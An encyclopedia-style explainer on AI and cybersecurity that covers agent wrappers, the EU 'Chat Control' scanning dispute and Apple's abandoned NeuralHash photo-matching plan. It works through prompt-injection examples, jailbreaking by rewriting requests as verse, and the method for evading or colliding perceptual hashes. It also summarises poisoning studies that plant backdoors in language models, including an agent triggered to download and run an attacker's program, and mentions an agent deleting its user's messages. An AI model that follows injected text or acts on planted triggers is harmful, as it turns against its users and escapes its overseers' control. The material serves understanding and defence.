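# Cybersecurity and artificial intelligence: attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and their effects on civil liberties

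## How computer security and machine learning affect each other

Computer security is the practice of keeping computer systems, and the information in them, under the control of the people entitled to control them. In machine learning, developers build software by adjusting a large set of numbers until the program's output fits a body of examples, rather than by writing out the rules it should follow. Chatbots, face recognition and modern spam filters all use machine learning, which is what most people now mean by artificial intelligence (AI).

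People can deceive or corrupt machine learning systems by methods that have no close counterpart in ordinary software, and they can use these systems to break into ordinary software or protect it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, divides the subject into cybersecurity for AI, AI in support of cybersecurity, and malicious use of AI. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira et al., 2025), written by members of the agency's advisory group, uses the same division. Security measures also affect users and researchers. To detect misuse of its model, a company has to look at what its customers type, and a government that restricts access to a dangerous model also restricts the researchers who would have studied it.

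### Basic terms of computer security

Security specialists usually ask which of three properties an attack damages. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information, so a thief who copies a clinic's patient files breaches it. Integrity means that data and programs change only as their owner permits, so a student who gets into a school's database and raises a grade damages it. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can damage it by flooding a shop's website with so much traffic that customers cannot load the page.

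A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner did not allow. For example, a login page might admit anyone who leaves the password blank. An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a program that tries a blank password on ten thousand accounts. The software's maker responds with a patch, a corrected version of the software, which here would reject blank passwords.

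Users still have to install the patch. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, told a congressional subcommittee that the "patch gap" is the time between when a fix is released and when a given user installs it. If a fix is published in March and a library installs it in May, the library's patch gap is two months, during which an attacker can still use the flaw.

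End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. When a messaging app uses it, the company running the app cannot read the messages it carries.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. A reporter's threat model might consist of a single company that can afford private investigators and wants to learn who leaked its accounts. Calling a system "secure" means little without a threat model. For example, end-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading messages, but not a partner who knows the phone's passcode.

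### How a model works and how an agent acts

The models behind current AI systems are neural networks. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a neural network as a set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The first layer transforms the input, the next layer transforms the result, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The weights are often random at first. A training program measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats.

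A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. After "four score and seven", for example, the most likely word is "years". The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is a poor assistant, so developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations with good answers, or have people or other AI systems grade its answers. Pre-training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less, and the smallest models run on a laptop.

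Who runs the model matters for security. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can see requests and refuse them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the provider's filters, and with some further training they can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Rescorla adds that a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it.

On its own a language model only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are pieces of software that can read a calendar, send an email or run a program. Between the model and the tools sits a program that Rescorla calls the agent wrapper. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting with Alice and Bob:

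1. The wrapper sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. The model outputs text in a special format that names the tool for checking availability and the two people concerned.
3. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, say that both are free on Tuesday at three. The user sees none of this.
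4. The model outputs a second request, now for the tool that creates invitations, and the wrapper runs that one too.
5. The wrapper reports to the model that the invitation exists. The model outputs an ordinary sentence confirming the meeting, and because this contains no tool request, the wrapper shows it to the user and the loop ends.

Developers can easily extend an agent by adding a tool's description to the list, without changing the model. This also means that an error in the model's text can become an action in the world. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee who worked on AI safety and whose agent started deleting all of the employee's messages, with no attacker involved.

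### Why learned systems are hard to secure

Programmers write ordinary software as rules. The program mostly behaves as they wrote it, and when it goes wrong, they can look for the faulty rule and correct it. A machine learning model's behaviour is instead fitted to data during training. Nobody has written down what the model should do with every input, and a model that behaves well on its training examples may still behave badly on new ones, even very similar ones. Many models also give different answers to the same input at different times, so passing a test is weaker evidence than it would be for a calculator.

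An attacker can search for inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong. Researchers have 3-D printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle, and made spectacles that fool face-recognition systems. Attackers often do not need access to the target system, because they can train a similar model, find an input that fools it, and use the same input on the target. Rescorla repeats the observation that optical illusions fool human eyesight in a comparable way, which suggests that the weakness may not be limited to today's designs.

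Defences of machine learning systems have so far been based more on experiment than on theory. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that some cryptographic methods come with proofs of security under stated conditions, while the widely used learning algorithms have none. Researchers have begun to prove limits on what certain defences can achieve, for example that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Optimising a system to resist attack may also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

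The other difficulty is specific to language models. When a user asks for a summary of a document, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the document all reach the model in one stream of text. Markers separate the parts, but nothing forces the model to treat the document purely as material to summarise. If the document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. In Rescorla's simplest example, a user asks the model to rate a paper from one to ten, and the paper contains an instruction to give it a ten. In 2025, a researcher found hidden lines of roughly this kind in 18 papers on a preprint site. In the meeting example, an attacker could insert instructions at step 3, where the wrapper passes the model calendar entries that other people may have written.

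Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into, say, a website's search box, and a badly written site runs it as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, marked as data that the database must never execute.

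The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison with SQL injection creates false hope. Its December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, so programmers have no separate channel for the data. According to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), the post's author doubts that defenders will ever remove the problem completely and advises them to focus on limiting the damage. NIST and the NCSC agree about the cause but disagree about whether the fix for SQL injection offers any guidance.

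Developers can limit the damage by designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person. For example, they can leave out the email tool when an agent reads strangers' web pages. Restricting tools protects against harmful actions but not against manipulated answers, so an agent with no tools can still give a paper a ten because the paper's text tells it to.

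### The standard classes of attack on models

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Their March 2025 edition was still the current one in early December 2026. The main classes are these:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it, as when marks on a stop sign lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign.
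- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, to change how the model later behaves.
- Model extraction: the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its design or weights, or to build a close substitute.
- Privacy attacks on training data: the attacker uses the model to recover records from its training data, or to find out whether a particular person's record was there.
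- Prompt injection: the attacker puts text into a language model's input that overrides the instructions of the developer or the user.

The goals in this taxonomy closely match the three properties of ordinary computer security. Specialists in attacks on machine learning use "privacy" for what others call "confidentiality". They apply the word to a company's secret weights as well as to a patient's record, so the taxonomy classes model extraction under privacy. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy also includes misuse, in which the attacker is a user trying to make the model produce something its provider has tried to prevent. People call this jailbreaking, and it can be surprisingly easy. Rescorla cites an experiment in which researchers got past the restrictions of several models by rewriting forbidden requests as verse.

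### AI in attack and defence: the forecast of 2018

A program that searches software for vulnerabilities is as useful for exploiting them as for fixing them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early and broad survey of the dangers, takes this as one of its starting points. Its 26 authors included Peter Eckersley of EFF and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic. EFF released the survey jointly with OpenAI, the universities of Oxford and Cambridge and other institutions. In its announcement, EFF stressed that computers are insecure to begin with and so are a poor platform for high-stakes machine learning.

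The central prediction for digital security was that AI would make personalised attacks cheap enough to carry out at scale. A generic fraudulent email costs almost nothing to send to a million people, but nearly all of them ignore it. A message based on research into one person's friends and work succeeds far more often, but takes hours of skilled labour. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do the research and the writing, so that people not previously worth the effort would become targets. They also foresaw faster discovery of vulnerabilities, malware that adapts to avoid detection, automated negotiation with ransomware victims, poisoned training data and the extraction of companies' models through queries.

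When the paper was written, there were no known, publicly documented attacks that used AI, only demonstrations by well-meaning researchers. In one demonstration, a system wrote tailored tweets that persuaded many recipients to click a link. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest between programs that attacked and defended computers automatically. The winner then did badly against human experts.

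Eight years later, the direction of the forecast looks right. Rescorla writes that existing models can mount sophisticated attacks and are very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and ENISA (2026) has issued recommendations for defenders who face "machine-speed threats". The survey's list of weaknesses in AI systems is more dated. It includes poisoning, altered inputs and badly designed goals, but not prompt injection, which was only named in 2022, after language models had become good at following instructions.

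Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. Rescorla judged in July 2026 that the situation favoured attackers and might do so for some time. One reason is that an attacker only has to find a flaw, while a defender has to write a patch and then wait for users to install it. Attackers can also target defensive AI. Vassilev and colleagues record several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mistrain its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through.

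In one of the survey's hypothetical scenarios, criminals use AI to spread ransomware to hundreds of millions of devices. Software makers respond by having uninfected machines break into infected ones and clean them. This stops the ransomware from spreading but permanently disables millions more devices, whose owners had no say.

### Who counts as an adversary

Companies usually draw up a threat model to protect a system's owner from outsiders and dishonest users, while digital-rights groups focus on threats to the person whose information is in the system. EFF's *Your Security Plan* asks readers what they want to protect and from whom, how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, how much trouble they will take to prevent it, and who their allies are. Its examples of adversaries include a hacker on a public network, "your boss", the police, a former partner and the reader's own government.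 EFF's *About Surveillance Self-Defense* adds corporations that mine personal data.

EFF's guide separates what an adversary could do from what it is likely to do. A mobile phone company, for example, has all of a customer's call records, but the risk that it will post them online to ruin the customer's reputation is low. The company is listed as an adversary because the records exist and someone with other intentions might obtain them, not because it is accused of anything.

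Many parties may gain access to the information people give AI systems. A person who asks a hosted chatbot about an illness or a debt gives the provider information that an email company or a video-call service would not normally need to process. The provider might misuse it, lose it to a thief or have to surrender it under a court order. An employer that supplies the chatbot may be able to read what its staff typed. Guariglia notes that governments exploit vulnerabilities for espionage and also defend their citizens against them. Some of the people at risk never chose to use the system. In Rescorla's example of software that transcribes medical appointments, a patient's words may pass through the clinic, the transcription company, the model's provider and the company that stores the health records, though the patient deals only with the clinic.

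The opposing view is that a provider's access to data often keeps its users safe. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google's spam filter works well because it learns from so many people's mail, and that cloud companies can stop criminals from using their machines only if they can recognise criminal use. They grant that this centralisation makes a successful break-in at the provider more damaging. The provider of an open-weight model cannot see how it is used on other people's computers, whether the user is a clinic guarding its patients' records or a criminal writing malware.

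## Scanning private messages for illegal images

Many online services compare the pictures people send and store with lists of known child sexual abuse images, and report matches to the authorities. This requires access to the pictures, which end-to-end encryption prevents. One proposed workaround is client-side scanning, in which a program on the user's device checks content before encryption or after decryption. The messaging company still cannot read messages in transit, but the program can report on what they contain.

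Apple announced the best-known scanning design in August 2021 but never put it into use. It covered photos uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, rather than messages. Since 2022, European Union institutions have been arguing about similar checks in messaging services.

### How Apple planned to match photos

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code, so an offender could evade a list of such codes by slightly resizing a picture. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a perceptual hash named NeuralHash, which gives the same code to a photo and to a copy that has been slightly cropped, resized or turned black and white.

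NeuralHash works in two stages. In the first, a neural network turns the picture into a list of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network until a picture and an altered copy of it produced nearly the same list, and unrelated pictures produced very different ones. The second stage reduces the list to 96 bits. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) identifies the method as hyperplane hashing. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 128 dimensions. NeuralHash has 96 fixed planes through the arrow's starting point, and for each plane it records a one if the arrow points to one side and a zero if it points to the other. In symbols, bit i is one when r_i · z > 0, where z is the list and r_i holds the numbers that define plane i.

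The chance that a random plane separates two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. At an angle of 0.18 degrees, that is 1 in 1,000 per plane, and all 96 bits agree about 91% of the time. At 1.8 degrees, they all agree only about 38% of the time, so the network must give altered copies of an image arrows that point in almost the same direction. Caudill (2021) points out that PhotoDNA, an older perceptual hash, gives altered copies similar codes, while NeuralHash is designed to give them identical ones. Identical codes made it simpler to compare codes under encryption.

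Apple planned the matching as follows:

1. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child-safety organisations give Apple the codes of known images. Apple transforms the list so that nobody can read it and stores it on users' devices.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone calculates its NeuralHash and checks it against the list by private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the others. The phone does not learn whether the photo matched.
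3. The phone puts the result, the code and a reduced version of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
4. Apple's server can remove the voucher's outer layer of encryption only if the photo matches. Each matching voucher gives the server one share of the key to the inner layer.
5. When an account passes a set number of matches, the server has enough shares to rebuild the key and open the matching vouchers. Apple's staff look at the pictures. If they confirm the match, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, and the user can appeal.

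A key can be split into shares using a straight line. Suppose the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on the line. Anyone with two shares can draw the line and find the key, but someone with only one learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve that takes thirty points to determine raises the threshold to thirty shares.

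Apple's expected starting threshold was also thirty matches, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). The threshold was meant to protect people from accidental matches. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches by accident. Among people who upload 10,000 photos, about one in a hundred would have a false match, but thirty independent accidental matches in one account would practically never happen. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. That figure does not cover false matches that somebody creates on purpose.

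### Adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs are inputs made to fool a model, such as the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Attackers find them by running something like the training procedure in reverse.

Let x be a picture, written as a list of pixel values, and let y be the right answer for it. The model's output is f(x), and the loss L measures how far that output is from y. In training, developers adjust the model's weights to make L small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make L large:

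maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any pixel value, and e is a limit small enough that a person doesn't notice the change. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate whether making each pixel brighter or darker increases the loss. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds e, and repeats. An attacker without a copy can submit many slightly different pictures and work out the direction from the model's answers.

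Tiny changes to an image can have large effects because there are so many pixels. A very simple model might multiply each of 100,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and classify the image by whether the total is above zero. An attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, which would move the total by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.03, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. A neural network is more complicated, but it often responds to small changes in a similar enough way for the attack to succeed.

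Against a matcher such as NeuralHash, the same search can produce two kinds of failure. Write h(x) for the picture's code.

- Evasion: the attacker starts with an illegal picture whose code is on the list and looks for a small d that makes h(x + d) differ from h(x). The picture looks the same but no longer matches.
- Collision: the attacker starts with a harmless picture and a code t from the list, and looks for a small d that makes h(x + d) equal to t. The picture still looks harmless but now matches.

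The attacker works with the sums r_i · z from which NeuralHash calculates the bits, because a bit stays the same until it flips and so doesn't show whether a small change to the image is bringing it closer to flipping. Evasion requires pushing only one of the 96 sums across zero, because Apple's system required identical codes. A collision is harder, since all 96 sums must end up on the side of zero that matches the target code. Evasion helps offenders, while a collision could harm an innocent person, for example if someone sends thirty doctored pictures to a rival whose phone automatically saves and uploads them.

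### Attacks on NeuralHash, and the end of the plan

Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from the company's operating system and published collisions, which are pairs of visibly different pictures with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version. Its plan also included a safeguard, quoted in the blog Educated Guesswork. Before a person reviewed pictures from a flagged account, Apple's server would check them with a second, independent perceptual hash, chosen to reject pictures altered to fool the first.

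The second hash would have made collisions harder to produce, since an attacker could not study it on a phone. It might not have stopped all of them, because inputs that fool one model sometimes fool another. It would have done nothing against evasion, since a picture that fails to match on the phone never reaches the second check.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), first posted two months before Apple's announcement, tested how easily altered images could evade the kind of perceptual hashes then proposed for client-side scanning. Its main attack was black-box, meaning that the attacker does not need to know how the hash works inside. It succeeded on more than 99.9% of images while preserving what they showed. Adding the altered copies to the list of known images would not stop the attack, because it could alter the same picture in many different ways.

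Another defence is to count a picture as a match even if its code differs in several places. This catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. The study estimated that a tolerance wide enough to hinder the attack would probably flag more than a billion images wrongly every day.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) examined NeuralHash itself a few months later and found that it failed against both changes calculated from its network and ordinary edits that required no knowledge of the network. The researchers advised keeping the list of codes secret, since a leak would make it easier to produce false matches in bulk. They also advised having an independent body check the list for material that is not criminal. They still concluded that companies should not install such systems on users' devices, because attackers, service providers and governments could all manipulate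 them.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, citing objections from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 it explained the decision to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the scanning. Apple made much the same argument its critics had made two years earlier, writing that scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that a system built to search for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance for other kinds.

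### Why rare crimes produce mostly false alarms

A scanner that looks accurate can be wrong about nearly every image it flags, even when no one is attacking it. Suppose a service carries 1 billion images a day and 1 in 1 million is illegal. The scanner detects 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal ones.

| | Images per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 1,000 | 900 |
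| Legal | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 1,000,900 reports, 900 are right, which is fewer than 1 in 1,000. In general, if p is the share of images that are illegal, s the share of those that the scanner detects and f the share of legal images it wrongly flags, the share of reports that are right is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the share of reports that are right depends almost entirely on f. For half of the reports in the example to be right, the scanner would have to wrongly flag fewer than one legal image in a million.

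Matching known images can plausibly reach such rates, because the scanner only has to recognise particular pictures. If it wrongly flagged 1 image in 100 million, it would produce about 10 false reports a day alongside the 900 true ones. Finding new images is much harder, because a classifier has to judge from the picture alone whether it shows abuse. It may wrongly flag a family's beach photos or a picture a parent has taken for a doctor. Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse, requires interpreting conversations, and it is often unclear whether a conversation is grooming.

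The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after it. A feature of the Messages app, announced along with the iCloud plan, uses a classifier on a child's phone to blur sexually explicit pictures and warn the child. Its design does not give Apple access to the messages, so a false alarm does little harm. When an alarm leads to a report, someone has to examine a private picture to find out whether the scanner was right. In the example, reviewers would look at a million innocent pictures a day.

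A much larger share of reports would be correct if the scanner checked only the accounts of people already under suspicion. Suppose 1 in 100 images in those accounts is illegal. Out of a million images, the same scanner would flag 9,000 illegal ones and 990 legal ones, so about nine in ten reports would be correct.

### The EU's two laws

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a permanent regulation against child sexual abuse on 11 May 2022. Opponents call it "Chat Control". The draft included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages on the user's device (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, Netzpolitik). The European Parliament rejected that part, and after years of negotiation the member states' governments in the Council of the EU did too. The Council's mandate of November 2025 also dropped the obligation to scan, but critics quoted in *EU Council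 Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said it would still put services under pressure to scan "voluntarily".

A separate, temporary law covers voluntary scanning. According to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), companies that had been scanning messages on messaging apps and web-based email needed an exemption when the EU's rules on confidential communications began to apply to those services in December 2020. The EU granted one in 2021 and extended it in 2024, until 3 April 2026.

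The Commission then wanted to extend the exemption by two more years. Parliament wanted it to end in August 2027, and wanted to limit searches for new material and grooming to cases where someone had made a concrete report. Negotiations with the Council failed, and on 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, as the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records. The exemption lapsed a week later. Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue voluntary detection, according to Digital Watch's *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns*.

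The EU revived the temporary law in July. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, describes a chaotic vote in Parliament under a rarely used procedure, and an exception for encrypted messages that satisfied neither side. The Council accepted Parliament's changes, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 now applies until 3 April 2028. It allows but does not require companies to scan messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan them, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

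The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) excludes any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". This also rules out checking a message on the phone just before it is encrypted. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, accept complaints from users and publish their error rates every year. A person must confirm suspected new material or grooming before the company reports it. Matches with known images don't need this check because they are less often wrong.

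The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Council favours voluntary scanning that can cover every user, while Parliament prefers compulsory scanning of suspects only. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament's negotiators insisted on searches aimed at individual users, with a judge's permission and only for known material. According to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming.

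By the summer, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. But the Council had warned that accepting the exception in the temporary law did not settle its position on the permanent one. In early December the German Bar Association objected to a proposal from Ireland, then chairing the Council, to remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter, the lawyers feared that this could allow client-side scanning.

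The seventh round of political talks, on 8 December 2026, ended without a deal. Breyer, a campaigner against scanning, blamed the governments for insisting that the mass scanning of people who are not under suspicion become permanent (*Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal*, 2026). The temporary law remains in force.

### The arguments for and against scanning

Supporters say scanning helps victims of child sexual abuse. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* summarises a Commission statement that reports of newly created abuse material had risen more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of the misuse of AI, and that reports of grooming had risen twelvefold. The Commission argued that companies' reports help to identify victims and investigate offenders, and that removing old images spares survivors further harm. European police chiefs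 have warned that end-to-end encryption prevents companies from noticing abuse and leaves investigators without evidence. When the temporary law lapsed, nearly 250 child-rights organisations called for a replacement. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that in December the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a deal.

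A rise in reports does not show how much abuse has risen, since companies may also be searching harder or flagging more innocent content. It also does not show how many children scanning has protected. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, pointed out that the Commission reached no clear conclusion in its own assessment of voluntary scanning on whether mass scanning was proportionate. Supporters can reply that the lack of good statistics is a reason to collect them rather than to stop scanning.

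Opponents object in principle to searching the messages of people who are not under suspicion. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, said that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, expects the courts to strike down any law that permits it. According to the temporary law's own preamble, voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and abused children need confidential ways to reach a trusted adult or a lawyer. The IWF responds that matching known images already works and preserves privacy. Apple's design protected privacy more than most, since it would have revealed nothing about photos that did not match.

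Critics of client-side scanning worry that it could be used to search for more than abuse images. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by a group of cryptography and security researchers, argued that it amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. EFF feared that governments would use Apple's system for mass surveillance. The list on the phone consists of unreadable codes, so a user cannot tell whether it covers only abuse images or also, say, a banned political cartoon. Apple answered that it would use only codes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, and would refuse any government's demand to add others. These safeguards make secret additions harder, but they depend on Apple keeping its word and on no government being able to legally compel it to do otherwise.

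Signal, an encrypted messaging app, has said that it would leave the EU rather than build scanning into its software. It argues that a program that inspects messages on the phone defeats the purpose of encryption and gives hackers something new to attack. AI assistants that read the contents of encrypted apps raise a similar concern. Hundreds of scientists have signed open letters against the EU proposal, arguing that scanners would make too many mistakes at this scale and that offenders could easily evade them. The evasion studies support the claim about evasion for offenders who make the effort. Supporters can answer that many offenders don't make the effort, since companies keep finding known images on services that openly scan for them.

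Targeted searches would avoid most of the false alarms and the scanning of innocent people, but they would also miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects. The Council has insisted that the permanent law should lead to at least as many detections as voluntary scanning does now. Reports required under the temporary law should provide better evidence on this dispute. Companies must publish their first figures on false alarms in early 2027, and by that summer governments must report how many children the scanning helped to identify and how many offenders the courts convicted.

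## Planting 250 documents in a model's training data

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the model itself by tampering with its training data, whereas the researchers who fooled NeuralHash altered only pictures. The usual goal is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

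Companies train language models on billions of web pages, and almost anyone can put text on the web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, the attacker controlled up to 0.1% of the data.

### The 2025 experiment

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing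 power efficiently.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

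They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. If a text has n tokens and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. The passages without it were the control, and the poisoned models continued them normally. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

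The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The gibberish appeared once a model had been trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

For the largest model, the arithmetic is:

- Planted text: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens
- All training text: 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion tokens
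- Planted share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. They made up less than a twentieth of that share in the largest model's dataset, and the attack still worked. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length, and twice as many if the dataset doubled. If the number of documents needed stays constant, attackers have more places to plant text in a larger dataset but no more work to do.

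This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

The main result concerns a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic cautions that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or to get past a model's safety training. Even the largest model tested was small by current standards, and the researchers did not give their poisoned models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

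Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset at all. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Harmful behaviours, larger models and persistence

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described planting a behaviour that could do serious damage. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When given the trigger, an agent would download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without altering the model again.

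Planting sample conversations for the model to imitate worked poorly. It was far more effective to plant ordinary-looking documents, such as software notes, stating as fact that the trigger calls for the download. The best trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would not have to insert the trigger later.

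With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The smallest agent did so for 13.1%. Allowing 32 attempts greatly raises these percentages. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

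This attack used about 500,000 documents, not 250. In a test with a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters, reducing the number of documents to 2,500 cut the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Making a model take harmful actions therefore seems to require far more planted text than making it produce gibberish, although the test with fewer documents used only one model size and one training run.

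Researchers disagree about whether backdoors survive later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, clean training barely weakened the backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead planted a brand preference, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, initially favoured the planted brand by 19 percentage points more than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning cut the difference to under 3 points, and larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor inserted one stage earlier. Whether the effect lasts probably depends on what the attacker plants, at which stage and in what form.

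Most tests on larger models use poisoned data in fine-tuning, which costs much less than pre-training. *PoisonForge* (2026) covered 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data, produced the planted behaviour in 38.8% of cases on average, and this rate had no consistent link to model size. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), an attack worked on more of its targets in a 27-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones.

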